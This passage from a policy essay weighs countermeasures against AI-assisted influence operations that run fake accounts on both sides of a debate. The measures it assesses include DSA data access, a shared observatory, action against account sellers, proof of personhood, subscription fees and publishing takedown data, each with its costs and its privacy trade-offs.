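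Platforms object that releasing more data would threaten users' privacy. Bekavac and Palmieri reply that X sold equivalent data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, so it can hardly be too sensitive to share with vetted researchers. Their reply answers the objection for public posts, but not for logins, phone numbers and private messages, which need much stronger safeguards.

The DSA's yearly risk reports are easier to get but less useful for this purpose. Scott and Jahangir (2026) explain in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Tech Policy Press has made them searchable through AI assistants. But Bekavac and Palmieri say the auditors have mostly checked procedures, and that X changed auditors after receiving the first round's only critical report. An auditor can confirm that a platform has a process for finding fake networks without learning how many it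 misses.

In August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine and added it to the list of services with special duties. In principle, researchers could now ask an AI company for internal data, as well as platforms. No one has tested whether that data could include the prompts of banned influence operators, and ordinary users have good reason to want their own prompts excluded.

### What the proposed measures would change

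A measure can hinder a two-sided operation by making something it needs more expensive or by giving investigators a signal that connects the two camps. Schroeder and colleagues made several of the main proposals, including a shared "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, charities and international bodies that would standardise evidence and publish verified incident reports.

An observatory could connect evidence that different companies hold, though it would not directly raise an operator's costs. For example, each platform could submit phone numbers from accounts it already suspects, after scrambling them with a shared secret key. The same number would produce the same code on Facebook and X, so the observatory could find a match without holding the number. The matching accounts could still belong to different operators who bought them from the same dealer.

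Some Americans see this kind of cooperation as censorship. Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, has accused the Global Engagement Center of "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. DiResta, who helped run the research partnership that supposedly acted as the proxy, replies that the center sent it 15 relevant tips, none of which asked for censorship. The partnership thought nine were worth a platform's attention, and platforms made their own decisions. DiResta is defending her own work, but the documents are public, so critics can check her claim.

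To limit the risk of abuse, Schroeder and colleagues would have the observatory gather evidence and leave penalties to regulators. But they also call on governments to launch it, which would invite the same accusation. The observatory would be easier to defend if it published its evidence and did not let governments decide which cases it pursues.

Action against account sellers would raise costs more directly. If verifying an American account cost as much as verifying a Japanese one, and a fifth of attempts succeeded, each working account would cost about $23. With a 50-day lifespan, keeping 100 accounts running would then cost about $47 a day instead of $2. This would add nearly half to the cost of the agent-run second side in the earlier example. If the personas first needed 90 days of ordinary posting, the increase would be about $270 a day, because the operator would have to start about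 six accounts for each one that lasted.

A seller's customer records could also show that one buyer supplied both sides of the debate. But people who fear their government may use rented phone numbers to register without revealing their own, and strict identity checks on SIM cards would expose them. Authorities could reduce this harm by pursuing wholesalers rather than individual buyers.

Requiring proof that each account belongs to a person would make it harder for one operator to run hundreds of agents. If each person could verify only one account per platform, an operator with 100 personas on each side of a debate would need credentials from 200 people. The operator could rent or steal those credentials, but either is harder than buying phone verification codes.

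Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that millions of people lack identification, that biometric checks threaten privacy and that real-name rules endanger dissidents. They propose allowing verified but anonymous posting. An independent body could check that someone is a real person and issue a token that hides their name from the platform. But the better the token protects anonymity, the less it helps investigators trace two accounts to one operator, so its main effect would be to make these operations more expensive.

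They also suggest symbolic subscription fees. At $1 per account per month, 100 personas would cost $100 a month, which a careful operator would hardly notice, while a farm of 200,000 accounts would cost $200,000. The payment records might be more useful than the fee itself if one card paid for accounts in both camps.

Limits on paid engagement would reduce what an operator gains. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms pay nothing for content that fake accounts spread, discount fake likes when ranking posts, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. Ending the payments would hurt a content farm that profits from angering both camps but would hardly affect an operator paid by a government. Discounting fake likes could affect both. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, probably because some of the accounts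 were more popular. An operator who can't buy visibility has to build a separate audience on each side.

Real campaigners would lose money or readers if a platform mistook them for one of these operations, a particular risk when their supporters post together. A platform could limit the damage by holding disputed payments until an appeal and leaving the posts up. Platforms profit from inflated activity, so someone independent would have to check their figures.

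Publishing takedown data with stance labels would do little to hinder operators, but it would give researchers evidence they now lack. For each removed account, a platform would release the posts, their dates and the engagement they received. Labels would record whether each post supported, opposed or took no clear position on a specific proposal, such as building the reservoir. Researchers could then measure how evenly an operator divided its activity between the two sides and whether detectors caught both equally well. Meta already shares technical indicators on GitHub that help others find an operator, but they don't show what the operator argued.

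Publishing data from removed accounts could expose real people whose accounts a platform had removed by mistake, as happened with the list of Russian accounts that Congress published. Platforms could wait for appeals, replace account names with codes and share the full text only with vetted researchers. They could also withhold the signals that led to a takedown, so that operators learn less about how to avoid another.

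Users may also object to a company sorting political opinions. Independent coders could label the posts instead, with at least two reading each post and any disagreements recorded in the data. They should start only after the platform has decided which accounts to remove, so the labels cannot influence that decision.
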